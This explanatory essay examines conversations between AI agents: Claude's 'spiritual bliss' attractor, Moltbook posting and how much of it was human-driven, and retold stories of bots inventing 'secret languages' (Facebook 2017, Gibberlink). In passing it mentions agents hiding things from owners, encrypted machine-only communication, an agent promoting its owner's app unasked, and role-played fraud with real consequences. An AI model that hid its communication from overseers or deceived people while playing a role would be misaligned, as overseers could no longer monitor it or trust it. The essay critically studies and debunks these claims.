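If two copies of a model talk for long enough, small habits can take over the conversation. The best-known example is in the safety report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company connected two instances of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the two soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, emojis or blank messages. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

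The company called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning one that conversations keep falling into, and said it had emerged without intentional training for it. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role. In one of these, Claude began by planning a criminal network and ended with "The gateless gate stands open." But when the two instances could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually stopped before the spiritual part. The set-up therefore had a large effect, since the most dramatic text came from conversations the models could not leave.

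Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a blog post from June 2025, explains the state by comparing it with repeated copying. When people had ChatGPT copy a picture and then copy each result, a bias too slight to notice in one copy built up until the people in the picture were caricatures. On the post's account, Claude has a similarly slight bias towards spiritual talk, and each instance's reply is a little more spiritual than the message it received. Bowman thinks this is about right. Fish is surprised that this one theme prevails so consistently, and points out that the conversations go through distinct phases, from philosophy to something manic and then to near silence, whereas simple amplification would predict more and more philosophy.

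Nearly every conversation between two instances develops in the same way, so the evidence that two minds have discovered each other is weak, although a reader who saw only the last few turns could easily think so. The exchange does matter, because the theme builds up over many turns, but each instance is talking to a copy with the same biases. It would be useful to know whether one instance writing both sides would arrive at the same theme.

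Conversations between other models settle into different patterns. The 2026 Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes 30-turn conversations that began from five open-ended prompts. Two copies of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, tended to design systems and frameworks, and in one conversation they produced a governance document with 15 articles and an annex. When a system prompt forbade frameworks and decision trees, they still built a branching decision procedure by turn 22. When Grok talked to a Claude model, the two invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a five-clause covenant to honour it and performed a "rite of encoding". Someone who found the governance document or the covenant on Moltbook might well report that agents had founded a state or a religion.

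The post also tested snapshots of OLMo, an open model, from different stages of its training. At one stage, every conversation became a loop of identical messages. At a later stage, four out of five ended in brief meditative remarks about being together. The study is small and mostly relies on one person's reading of the transcripts. Still, the same kind of conversation ended differently after different amounts of training, which is hard to explain by anything that developed between the two copies during the conversation.

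Ko and Geiping measured end states more systematically. They converted each reply into a list of numbers, so that similar replies had similar numbers, and looked at where each model's debates with its own copy ended. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's endpoints was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of its own. The models' endpoints remained separate even when both sides had a neutral role.

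They then paired different models and measured how far each moved from its usual endpoint towards its partner's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way). GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku only 0.266. These figures may overstate the influence, because random variation in where a model's own debates end would push the measure above zero even if partners had no effect. A simpler comparison also supports the finding that partners matter. Models commented on the conversation itself more often when paired with Claude Haiku, which does this a lot, than when paired with copies of themselves. Agents do influence one another, so training alone doesn't explain everything in a transcript.

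### Persona files and social feedback

Owners can change these habits through an agent's files. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One agent had the default set-up. Four differed from it in their persona file, four in their model, and four in their operating rules, which covered how freely they could act and whether they kept a memory. The default agent averaged 92 words per post or comment.

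| What differed | Shortest average | Longest average |
|---|---|---|
| Persona file | 9 words (Oracle) | 261 words (Explainer) |
| Model | 96 words (GPT 5.4) | 216 words (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Operating rules | 66 words (Drifter) | 93 words (Ghost) |

The persona files had the largest effect, partly because they prescribed much of the behavior the researchers measured. Oracle's file includes the line "One precise sentence beats a paragraph" and forbids questions, and Oracle asked none. Contrarian's file includes an instruction to look for threads with strong consensus, and Contrarian used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the default agent. Each condition had only one agent, so smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, Ghost had no memory and was instructed to be cautious, yet it posted in eleven communities, more than any other agent.

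The agents also socialized partly because their instructions required it. All thirteen had a file listing what to do in every session: reply to comments on their posts, find three posts that interested them, comment, upvote, and follow any agent they had upvoted several times. A map of who replied to whom would have shown an active community, but most of that activity followed instructions the researchers had written.

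Wilson and colleagues did not vary the feedback that agents received, so their experiment cannot show whether configuration matters more than social life. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examines the effects of feedback across Moltbook. The researchers checked whether each successive batch of an agent's posts moved towards the subjects and style of its best-rated earlier posts and away from those of its worst-rated. The agents moved no more than they appeared to when the researchers shuffled the ratings at random. After an agent commented on a post, its later posts also moved no closer to that post than to others from the same day that it had not commented on. Li and colleagues conclude that agents follow a course set by their model or initial prompt, though they did not test this directly.

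This result and Ko and Geiping's come from different situations, so they don't necessarily conflict. In a debate, the partner's words are in the prompt for every reply, whereas on Moltbook an old thread affects a new post only if something from it is still in the agent's session or memory. The Moltbook measures also capture broad changes in content and wording, so they would probably not detect a small new practice such as adding a source.

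Persona files may also control an agent's style more than its decisions. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned books and scripts into simulated worlds and compared each character's choices with the same model's choices without the persona. In three choices out of four, the model's default was already consistent with the persona. Where the two differed, the model was usually more cautious than the character. An agent with a rebellious persona file might therefore write like a rebel but still do roughly what the model would have done without the file.

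### Borrowed words can still organise behaviour

The agents' vocabulary can still be meaningful even though the model learned it from people. People inherit their words too. The members of a new committee didn't invent the veto, but when one of them uses it, the motion stops. If an agent on Pell's board wrote "I veto this" and the others stopped editing the archive, although they carried on after milder objections, the word would have the same effect there as in the committee. It would not have that effect if the others thanked the agent for its veto and went on editing.

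Fiction can also change what a model does. In the *Story Imprinting* experiments, researchers further trained a model on stories about human characters, which contained no direct evidence about the Assistant's character. The Assistant still picked up traits from characters who resembled it, such as a habit of talking about crows in certain circumstances. Shanahan and colleagues had already warned that role-played actions can have real consequences once an agent can use email or a bank account, since someone who sends money to a fraudulent agent loses it even if the agent was playing a part.

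The covenant between Grok and Claude is a harder case. Before they wrote it, Claude had vowed to flag its uncertainties. Several turns later, Claude broke off to say, in the name of honesty, that the two seemed to be repeating themselves, and Grok agreed, citing its "covenant-compass". The covenant may have contributed, or Claude might have broken off anyway and Grok might have agreed with whatever Claude said. One could test this by deleting the covenant from the conversation and rerunning the later turns.

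## Hidden human input on Moltbook

An agent's owner, or anyone else who can get into its account, may also have written what it posts. Researchers have studied this most closely on Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities called submolts. Under its rules, only AI agents could post, and people could only watch. A typical agent ran on OpenClaw and visited the site on a timer.

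### The first weeks

Within days the agents seemed to be doing much more than chatting. They debated whether they were conscious, promoted cryptocurrencies, declared humans obsolete and discussed a private language. A crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism had begun, and a post on 29 January announced that "The Church of Molt is open", with 63 seats left for prophets. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues examined nine days of posts and comments and reported that agents had developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days.

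Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) titled a blog post *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, but he also named OpenClaw there as the software he thought most likely to end in disaster. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* compared the site to a Rorschach test, in which sceptics saw enthusiasts frightened by their own reflection and enthusiasts saw a near future of agents working together.

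Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) cites MIT Technology Review, which described even the posts that bots wrote as "more puppetry than autonomy". One developer of business agents went too far in telling the magazine that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". An owner who connects an agent to Moltbook and goes to bed has set the agent up, but may have no idea what it will post overnight.

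According to Platformer, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, connected his own agent to Moltbook and found that its posts read much like other agents' posts. This was only one agent, but it suggests that owners did not need to dictate such posts. Alexander also pointed to Claude's drift towards talk of consciousness, which would explain why the subject was so common on a site where many agents ran on Claude.

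In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Alexander suggests setting aside whether the agents mean what they write and asking about causes and effects. For example, if an agent complains that its owner is making it work on a tedious cryptocurrency site, we can ask whether the site exists. Outside observers could not find this out for most posts.

### Who could post

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone on the internet. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that only about 17,000 human accounts owned those agents, an average of 88 each. A person could register millions of agents with a simple loop.

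The ratio of agents to owners reflects the inflated agent count more than it reflects who wrote the posts. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found that about 185,000 agents posted or commented in the site's first eight months, roughly 12% of the 1.5 million registered. For agents active in the first two weeks, the data behind *The Moltbook Illusion* suggest an average of about three per owner.

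People could get their own words onto the site in several ways. An owner could tell an agent what to post. Someone with an agent's access key could bypass the model and send a post directly to the site as a web request, and the post would look the same to readers. The open database contained every agent's keys, so a stranger could have done this in any agent's name. Anyone could also edit existing posts without logging in, and Wiz changed one as a test. Moltbook had secured the keys and blocked this editing by the early hours of 1 February, but a key copied earlier would have kept working until the site replaced it. Wiz showed that such impersonation was possible, but not how often it happened.

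Some research on Moltbook nevertheless takes the site's description at face value. The presentation of *Agents in the Wild* states that humans cannot post directly, and the socialization study by Li and colleagues states that no human users take part. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more careful. It acknowledges that it did not check whether the accounts were non-human, and limits its findings to text that looks as though an agent wrote it.

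### Telling people from timers

*The Moltbook Illusion*, by Ning Li of Tsinghua University, uses the timing of agents' posts to look for human involvement. An agent that acts only on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, but the intervals should be uneven if a person prompts it whenever they have an idea.

Ning Li measures how unevenly an agent posts with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by their mean. Suppose two agents each make six posts over twenty hours, with a mean gap of 4 hours. The first leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours. These differ from the mean by 0, 0, 1, −1 and 0 hours, so the average squared difference is 0.4, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.63 hours. Dividing by the mean gives a coefficient of about 0.16. The second agent leaves gaps of 1, 1, 2, 1 and 15 hours. Its average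 squared difference is 30.4 and its standard deviation is about 5.51 hours, so its coefficient is about 1.38.

An agent with a coefficient below 0.5 counts as autonomous, one above 1.0 as human-influenced, and one in between as mixed. By these thresholds, the first agent was posting on its timer and a person was influencing the second. The calculation uses only posts, because comments often respond to something another agent has just written.

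Ning Li published a first version on 7 February 2026 and later revised it, extending the data from ten days to fourteen. In the revised version, 15.3% of agents were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed. These percentages cover only the 9,838 agents, out of 55,932, that had at least five posts. The method therefore labels fewer than one in ten agents on the site as human-influenced and leaves the 82% with fewer than five posts unclassified.

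The first version of *The Moltbook Illusion*, from February, had a very different split. It classified 26.5% of agents with at least three posts as autonomous, 36.8% as human-influenced and 36.7% as mixed. Some of the change comes from watching for longer, since agents that looked regular over a few days often looked irregular over two weeks.

Ning Li used keyword searches to find the earliest item on each of six themes that made headlines, then checked how regularly the agent that wrote it posted. He also compared how common each theme was before and after a shutdown of the site. He classed a theme as probably human in origin if its first poster kept an irregular schedule or if its share of posts more than halved after the shutdown, with an exception for phrases that Moltbook itself had suggested.

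| Theme | First poster's timing | Fall in share after the shutdown | Ning Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.53-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.88-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.48-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.22-fold | Human |
| "My human" | Unknown | 3.93-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret language | Unknown | 1.55-fold | Mixed |

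No theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. But timing was known for four first posters, and autonomous agents made up only 15.3% of those the method could classify. If those four had been drawn at random from the classified agents, there would be about a 50% chance that none was autonomous (0.847 to the fourth power is 0.51). The number of first posters with irregular timing is also inconsistent: it is four in the revised abstract but three in the paper's own analysis.

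The identity of the first poster may not matter much anyway. Agents running on Claude could have raised consciousness independently, so we learn little about the 14,783 items that Ning Li's search found from knowing which did so first. Li also reads the style of the founding posts as human, citing the sophistication of the first consciousness post and the absurd humour of the Church of Molt. Language models readily produce both, as Grok and Claude did when they wrote a covenant in honour of an invented colour.

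### What uneven timing can mean

Ning Li acknowledges that nobody knows how often the timing method is right, because there is no list of Moltbook posts known to come from people or from unprompted agents. An unprompted agent can also look human for ordinary reasons.

The simplest explanation for irregular posting without human input is that an agent may visit on schedule but sometimes decide not to post. Suppose it posts on a fraction p of its visits and makes each decision independently. Over many posts, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between them approaches the square root of 1 − p. An agent that posts on a tenth of its visits would have a coefficient of about 0.95, at the edge of the human-influenced range, even with no human input. It would be classified as autonomous only if it posted on more than three-quarters of its visits.

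Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, recovered old copies of Moltbook's instructions to its agents and found that the site shortened the interval between visits from four hours to thirty minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Ning Li's fourteen days. An agent that followed the schedule exactly, with ten gaps of four hours and then forty of half an hour, would have a coefficient of variation of about 1.17, which would classify it as human-influenced. Any long outage would have a similar effect. Ten gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours give about 1.51. Li's paper describes removing gaps of less than a second, but no adjustment for the schedule change or for outages.

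Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, adds more causes of irregular posting, including mentions by other agents, retries after the site refuses a request, and a closed laptop. She accepts that regular posting around the clock is good evidence of automation, but regards irregular posting as weak evidence of a person. One of her examples is an agent called eudaemon_0, which wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, including two of more than 700 characters each that arrived less than a millisecond apart. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their study were irregular, with typical gaps of under four minutes. They counted comments as well as posts, so this isn't a direct test of Ning Li's method, but it shows that software can be very irregular.

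Observers can also mistake regular posting for a lack of human input. Timing can at best show what triggered a post, not who supplied the ideas in it. A person can schedule posts at even intervals, and a perfectly regular agent may be posting its owner's opinions from a persona file.

If the timing of posts did reveal human involvement, one would expect it to agree with other signs, such as advertising or announcements that a task is done. In the first version of the paper, Ning Li reported that it did and presented this as support for the method. In the revised version, the association is close to zero. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, is 0.04 both between timing and content and between timing and the kind of account that owns the agent. Li now argues that timing and content capture separate aspects of human influence. That may be true, but he concedes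 that content then can't confirm his interpretation of timing, and he relies on the shutdown as evidence instead.

### The shutdown

According to Ning Li's paper, a security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, and the site cancelled every agent's access key before reopening. Li treats this as a natural experiment. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, so Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first.

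The comparison has several problems. Its 36.9% figure is close to the human-influenced share in the first version, but the revised version puts that share at 54.8%. The difference is still large with the newer figure, but nobody seems to have recalculated it. The outage also left a very long gap in the record of any agent that posted before it and again soon after, and that gap alone could make the agent look irregular.

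The paper also gives two accounts of which agents came back. In one, people had to reconnect their agents by hand, and the irregular agents led the return. In the other, agents on timers "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before their owners re-engaged, which is meant to explain why 47.9% of agents were regular between 3 and 6 February. The figures behind them cover different periods and could both be right, but the explanations conflict. If the site really cancelled every key, no agent could return until its owner did something, so an early return would show only that the owner was attentive.

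In the revised version, the site was offline from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, about 68 hours. One passage of the first version gives the start date as 1 February, which would shorten the outage to about 44 hours. The revised version uses the 31 January date to divide "before" from "after".

Other records make it doubtful that the site was down for either period. Wiz first contacted Moltbook more than four hours after the supposed January start, and was editing a live post around half past midnight. Lewis quotes posts dated 1 and 2 February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues show a burst of activity on 2 February. There may have been a shorter or partial outage, in which case many of the agents sorted into "before" and "after" are in the wrong group.

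The decline of the viral themes doesn't show that owners had been driving them. The phrase "my human" fell almost fourfold, more than consciousness or Crustafarianism, and Ning Li attributes that phrase to the platform's instructions. A theme could therefore decline sharply without any owner losing interest. Three-quarters of the agents that the paper first classed as autonomous never posted again in the extended period, and advertising took up a growing share of the site. Either change could have made the early themes less common.

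Ning Li notes that he wrote the paper in under three weeks, with a lot of help from AI tools, and that errors may remain. In the first version, threads started by autonomous agents drew more comments than threads started by human-influenced agents, but this finding reversed in the second version. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which had looked at the site's first three days, called the question of who wrote what "fundamentally ambiguous". The timing method was meant to overturn that judgement, but it hasn't done so for individual posts.

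### Clearer signs of control

Some of the evidence for human control is much stronger. Ning Li found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments in his initial data, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. The comments were more varied than usual, which is weak evidence against a single operator, but four unconnected agents would be very unlikely to comment so close together on 877 posts. Someone who took each comment as a separate agent's reaction would have greatly overestimated how many agents were reacting.

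Moltbook's operators had a wider influence. When an owner connected an agent, the agent added a line to its own timer file with instructions to fetch and follow a checklist from Moltbook's server. The operators could edit that checklist to change what thousands of agents did on their next visit. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to the site's instructions and compared activity before and after each.

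On 8 February, for example, Moltbook capped what new agents could do on their first day, and the average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Around 1 March, a new checklist told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48%. Activity on the site was also changing for other reasons, and the server enforced the February cap, so that drop doesn't show whether agents follow instructions. But the March checklist did not cap posts, and the drop in posts was the largest that Zerhoudi and colleagues linked to any of the six changes.

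The timing method cannot detect this kind of influence. An agent that fetched the checklist every thirty minutes and followed it would count as autonomous, even though a person wrote the checklist.

### Why studies of one site disagree

Suppose Pell had joined Moltbook and announced a church. Forty agents commented, Pell answered none of them, and the next day all forty were writing about something else. A researcher who sorted posts by topic would find posts about a religion. One who counted comments would find a popular post among many ignored ones, much as on Reddit. One who mapped who answered whom would find no conversation, and one who compared the agents' posts before and after would find that the church had changed nothing. All four would be right about the thread, but each could report a different result.

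*Agents in the Wild* draws its evidence for religion and governance from what agents wrote, but its evidence for an "illusion of sociality" from how they interacted. It classes 88.8% of comments as shallow.

The resemblance to human communities comes mostly from statistics about attention. De Marzo and colleagues collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to October 2026. A few posts drew enormous discussions while most drew little, and the rate of new comments on a post fell roughly in inverse proportion to its age. Both patterns are familiar from human social media. On Reddit, upvotes grow about in step with the number of comments, but on Moltbook a discussion ten times as large had only about six times the upvotes.

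Moltbook copied Reddit's design, which makes the two sites easy to compare but could also explain their similarities. A feed that favours posts with high scores will concentrate attention on a few of them, and a feed that favours new posts will draw attention away from old ones, whether the readers are people or agents. These patterns are therefore not evidence that agents have relationships or a culture. Moltbook's famous period was also brief. In the long-run data, the number of agents active each week peaked at about 124,000 and then fell to less than a tenth of that.

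Researchers usually measure relationships between agents by reciprocity. A link runs from one agent to another when the first comments on the second's post, and reciprocity is the share of links that also run the other way. Ning Li reports 1.09%, *MoltNet* 2.9%, Zerhoudi and colleagues 3.3%, and *Agents in the Wild* 4.1%. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports 19.7%, eighteen times the lowest figure.

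Part of the spread comes from definitions, because the last of these studies counts replies to any content, including comments, while Ning Li counts only comments on posts. Missing data also lowers measured reciprocity. A crawl that catches a random half of all links will halve it, because the return link will be missing for half of the reciprocated links it catches. Ning Li's revised data has full threads for only 11.6% of the comments posted in the period. The dates covered also matter. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, 94.6% of posts had a comment, compared with only 40.4% over the forty days that Zerhoudi and colleagues covered.

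Even the highest figure is below the 20% to 70% that these papers cite for human networks. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compared Moltbook with Reddit and found that one-to-many communication dominated Moltbook, with far less two-way exchange. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that mutual links were rarer than in comparable randomised networks. Agents seldom answered one another, and this is among the best-established findings about the site.

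Until March, 91.4% of authors on Moltbook never commented in their own threads, possibly because the checklist had no step telling agents to look for replies to their posts. The March checklist made replying the top priority, but authors took part no more than before in the four days of data that followed. Four days is too short to tell whether agents ignored the instruction or needed longer to adopt it.

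Studies of whether agents change also seem to contradict each other. Ming Li and colleagues found no lasting effect of feedback or interaction on what agents wrote. To test for shared memory, they published 45 posts asking about influential users and notable posts, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*. Fifteen posts drew comments, and five of those drew an answer naming a user or post. Most of those answers named one that was invalid or didn't exist. A low response was likely because most posts on the site went unanswered, but the invented references are harder to explain.

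*MoltNet*, by contrast, reports that agents respond strongly to upvotes. It calculates the share of each agent's posts that came after its most popular one. This measures how much agents write, whereas Li and colleagues measured what they write about, so both results could hold. But the *MoltNet* measure is weak evidence that upvotes had any effect. An agent whose most popular post came early will have written most of its posts afterwards whether or not it noticed the votes. The shuffled ratings that Li and colleagues used guard against such coincidences.

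The studies also use different datasets. *MoltNet* counts 356,389 posts from a token-trading scheme on 9 February alone. Ning Li's collection, which he describes as complete, has 226,938 posts for the whole period up to 10 February. Any percentage of "all posts" will depend heavily on whether the data include the token-trading posts.

### Human ideas that agents pass on

A theme can come from a person and still spread among agents. Fortune (2026) noted that one bot's post about robot consciousness can prompt similar posts from every bot that reads it. Ning Li labels a theme as human if it began with a person, however it spread afterward, so the labels capture little of this spread among agents.

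Lewis traces how Islamic terms spread from an agent called AI-Noon, which assisted a Muslim household in Singapore and had Sufi traditions and prayer reminders in its set-up. On 29 January, AI-Noon described *isnad*, the chain of narrators by which Islamic scholars judge whether a saying of the Prophet is authentic, as an early form of error correction. It also introduced the word *ikhlas*, or sincerity, which had not appeared on the site before. Within hours, eudaemon_0 was using AI-Noon's vocabulary to discuss its own identity files. It later applied *isnad* to deciding which software add-ons agents should trust. In early February, an agent called Kindred_Stardust credited eudaemon_0 with the idea and extended it to memory files.

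Both models presumably knew the words from training, and a person could have prompted any of these posts. But the order of first appearances, the unusual choice of term and the explicit credit make copying between agents the most likely explanation. Lewis also concludes that eudaemon_0 had written the idea into its own memory, which is plausible, but it could instead have picked the idea up again from old threads. The exchange would barely affect a count of reciprocity, because eudaemon_0 replied to AI-Noon only eight times and never on one of AI-Noon's posts. It might not show up in an average over thousands of agents either. AI-Noon got the idea through a household's religious life, and the other agents turned it into advice about software security that, as far as anyone can tell, no person had asked for.

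## How excerpts are selected and retold

Most people who formed a view of Moltbook did so from a screenshot, or a news story about one, without ever searching its archive. By the time they saw it, several people had decided what to keep, and each decision removed something a reader would need to judge what the agents had done.

### From archive to headline

Suppose a journalist searches Pell's board for the words "rule" and "agreed". The search finds Pell's proposal and Oriel's reply but misses every thread where an agent proposed a rule and nobody agreed, so readers will not learn how many such threads there were. Sorting by popularity skews the sample in another way. *Agents in the Wild* found that adversarial posts on Moltbook drew six times the engagement of ordinary ones. The most upvoted post in the site's first days, with 316,416 votes, came from an agent that declared itself king.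 Astral Codex Ten attributes the votes to a human exploiting the voting system to promote a cryptocurrency.

The journalist then picks one exchange. Any exchange with a reply is unusual; *The Moltbook Illusion* cites an analysis in which over 93% of comments received none. Hostile posts are unusual too. *Agents in the Wild* measured 21 times as much pro-human as anti-human sentiment, so only about one in 22 expressions of either was anti-human. A journalist could therefore publish a hundred genuine screenshots of hostile posts and still give readers a badly wrong impression of the site.

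A screenshot of the two posts leaves out Pell's persona file, anything the owners typed, and whatever happened next, including whether Oriel ever cited a source. The Daily Dot reports that one Moltbook user published screenshots showing how they had directed their bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". Without those screenshots, the post would have looked like the bot's own idea.

Whoever shares the excerpt then adds a caption, perhaps "AI agents write their own laws", and people read the exchange with that interpretation already in mind. Other outlets repeat the caption to readers who can no longer compare it with the posts. Those readers may treat five stories based on the same screenshot as independent confirmations.

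### How often chance produces something striking

Ning Li's Moltbook collection contains 226,938 posts. If one post in 10,000 is striking by chance, the collection should contain about 23 striking posts. A writer could fill a long article by quoting those posts accurately.

Suppose that a pattern, such as two agents agreeing to hide something from their owners, has a 0.3% chance of appearing in any one transcript. The chance that 1,000 independent transcripts all lack it is 0.997^1000, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one contains it is about 95%.

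But transcripts are often not independent. *The Moltbook Illusion* cites a finding that about a third of messages on the site duplicated viral templates. If the 1,000 transcripts were 100 sets of ten identical copies, the chance of finding the pattern would fall to 1 − 0.997^100, about 26%. But if it did appear, it would do so at least ten times, and readers could easily mistake it for a movement.

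These calculations also assume that the reader chose the pattern beforehand, but people tend to decide what is striking after they have read it. A reader might be equally impressed by any of 20 things, such as a secret language, a new religion or a plea for freedom. If each has a 0.3% chance of appearing in a transcript, independently of the rest, then 50 transcripts offer 20 × 50 = 1,000 opportunities for one to appear. The reader again has a 95% chance of finding at least one, after reading a twentieth as many transcripts.

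These rates are invented, and a screenshot doesn't reveal the real ones. The count would be informative if the background rate were known. For example, if chance alone should produce 23 striking posts and the collection contained 400, there would probably be another cause.

Saying in advance what would count as emergence also helps. In early February, a few Moltbook agents proposed a strike for 1 March, in which agents would switch to open-source models for 24 hours. Astral Codex Ten wrote at the time that even a small strike would be evidence that Moltbook was "real" in an interesting sense. Agents can fail a test like that, whereas an observer who waits to see what they do can nearly always find something impressive.

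### Facebook's negotiating bots

The best-known story about machines inventing a language began with a bargaining experiment. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained pairs of bots to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each bot had private values for the items, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. One bot then practised against another, and training reinforced whatever earned it more points.

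The researchers updated only one bot in each pair during this practice because they had found that updating both "led to divergence from human language". After every four updates based on points, they also trained the bot to imitate people again. The finished bots wrote English, and few of the people who later negotiated with them seemed to realise that they were machines.

Facebook itself made the first exaggeration. In a June 2017 blog post, it explained the divergence by saying that "the agents developed their own language for negotiating", a stronger claim than the paper's. In July the website Co.Design published an exchange between two bots called Bob and Alice. The story's summary line, preserved in the Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can’t Understand. Should We Stop It?* (2017), describes Facebook's researchers noticing that their bots were using a new language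 and ends with "Then they stopped it". A reader could take "it" to mean either the use of that language or the whole experiment.

BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced how the story spread. On 29 July the website Inquisitr combined the exchange with a comparison to *The Terminator*. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr the next day, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets took the story from IANS. IANS also placed the incident just after a public quarrel between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg in late July, though the paper had come out in mid-June.

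Later retellings said that Facebook had shut the bots down. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) reported that the company had abandoned the experiment. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) points out that the stories in four British newspapers all went back to Facebook's June post, so their agreement added no evidence. Co.Design's author told BOOM that, as he understood it, Facebook had reprogrammed the bots to use English. He added that this probably involved switching them off briefly.

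It is less clear whether Bob and Alice had a language. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) translates "i i can i i i everything else" as "I'll have three, and you have everything else." BOOM quotes Bob as "I can can I I everything else." These may be different lines, but if repetition stood for quantity, a retelling that dropped one "i" would change the offer. In a longer extract reproduced by the Poetry Foundation, Bob goes from five i's to three while Alice repeats almost the same line about balls. The bots could be haggling in a code or stuck in a loop. One could find out by checking whether the number of repetitions matched what each bot ended up with.

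Some of the debunking went too far. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) described "a pair of dumb bots" that were hardly speaking a language at all. The claim that Facebook shut the bots down out of fear was false, but they did drift away from English as they learned from each other, without any designer asking for it. Kahn also notes that Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel of OpenAI published work in 2017 in which agents trained to coordinate on tasks developed a compositional language, one that builds messages out of reusable parts.

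### Gibberlink

In February 2025 a video showed two voice agents on a phone call, one trying to book a hotel for a wedding. They found out that both were AI, agreed to use "Gibber Link mode" and began exchanging beeps. BroBible's *Video Of AI Chatbots Speaking To One Another Using A ‘Secret Language’* reported that the video had more than 16 million views within the week.

Two engineers, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, had built the demonstration at a hackathon in London. *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes how it worked. Each agent had a tool that ended the spoken call and continued the conversation through ggwave, an existing open-source program that sends data as sound. Each was instructed to use the tool once it realised that the other party was an AI and the other party had agreed to switch. Starkov wrote that the agents had not come up with the protocol and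 were "explicitly prompted" to switch to it.

The retellings left that instruction out. NDTV's *2 Agents On A Phone Call Realise They Are AI Bots* (2025) called the beeps a "secret machine-only language", and Lokmat Times' *AI Chatbots Discover They're Bots and Speak in Secret Language (Watch Video)* reported that the bots "appeared to have developed" it. The video could give this impression without being cropped, even though it showed evidence to the contrary. According to *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?* by ElevenLabs, whose voice software the engineers used, the screens in the video displayed highlights of the conversation as text. Anyone could also decode the beeps with ggwave's free web page.

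ElevenLabs says that nobody had told either agent that the other was an AI, so each did have to recognise for itself when its instruction applied. This was easy for the hotel's agent, because the caller introduced itself as an AI.

Imitations followed, including a clip of three chatbots switching to Gibberlink. In *Can AI chatbots speak in their own 'secret' language?* (Nilsson-Julien, 2025), Pidkuiko says that many such videos show phones that are not communicating, with the sounds edited in afterwards. This otherwise careful fact-check ends by repeating another story about a secret language without correcting it, stating that Facebook abandoned its 2017 experiment after two programs began conversing in a language only they understood.

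### The Moltbook screenshots

A year later, screenshots of Moltbook agents discussing private communication spread widely. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, looked into the three most viral. Kahn reports that two were linked to human accounts that marketed AI messaging apps, and that the third showed a post that did not exist.

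A link to a marketing account shows that someone had a motive, but not who wrote the words. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar case, in which the agent eudaemon_0 campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents and favored an app that its own owner had made. The owner may have dictated the posts, or the agent may have promoted the app unasked because it knew about its owner's project, behavior the blog calls "excessive AI loyalty". The screenshot leaves out who made the app, a fact that makes a conspiracy against humans much less likely in either case.

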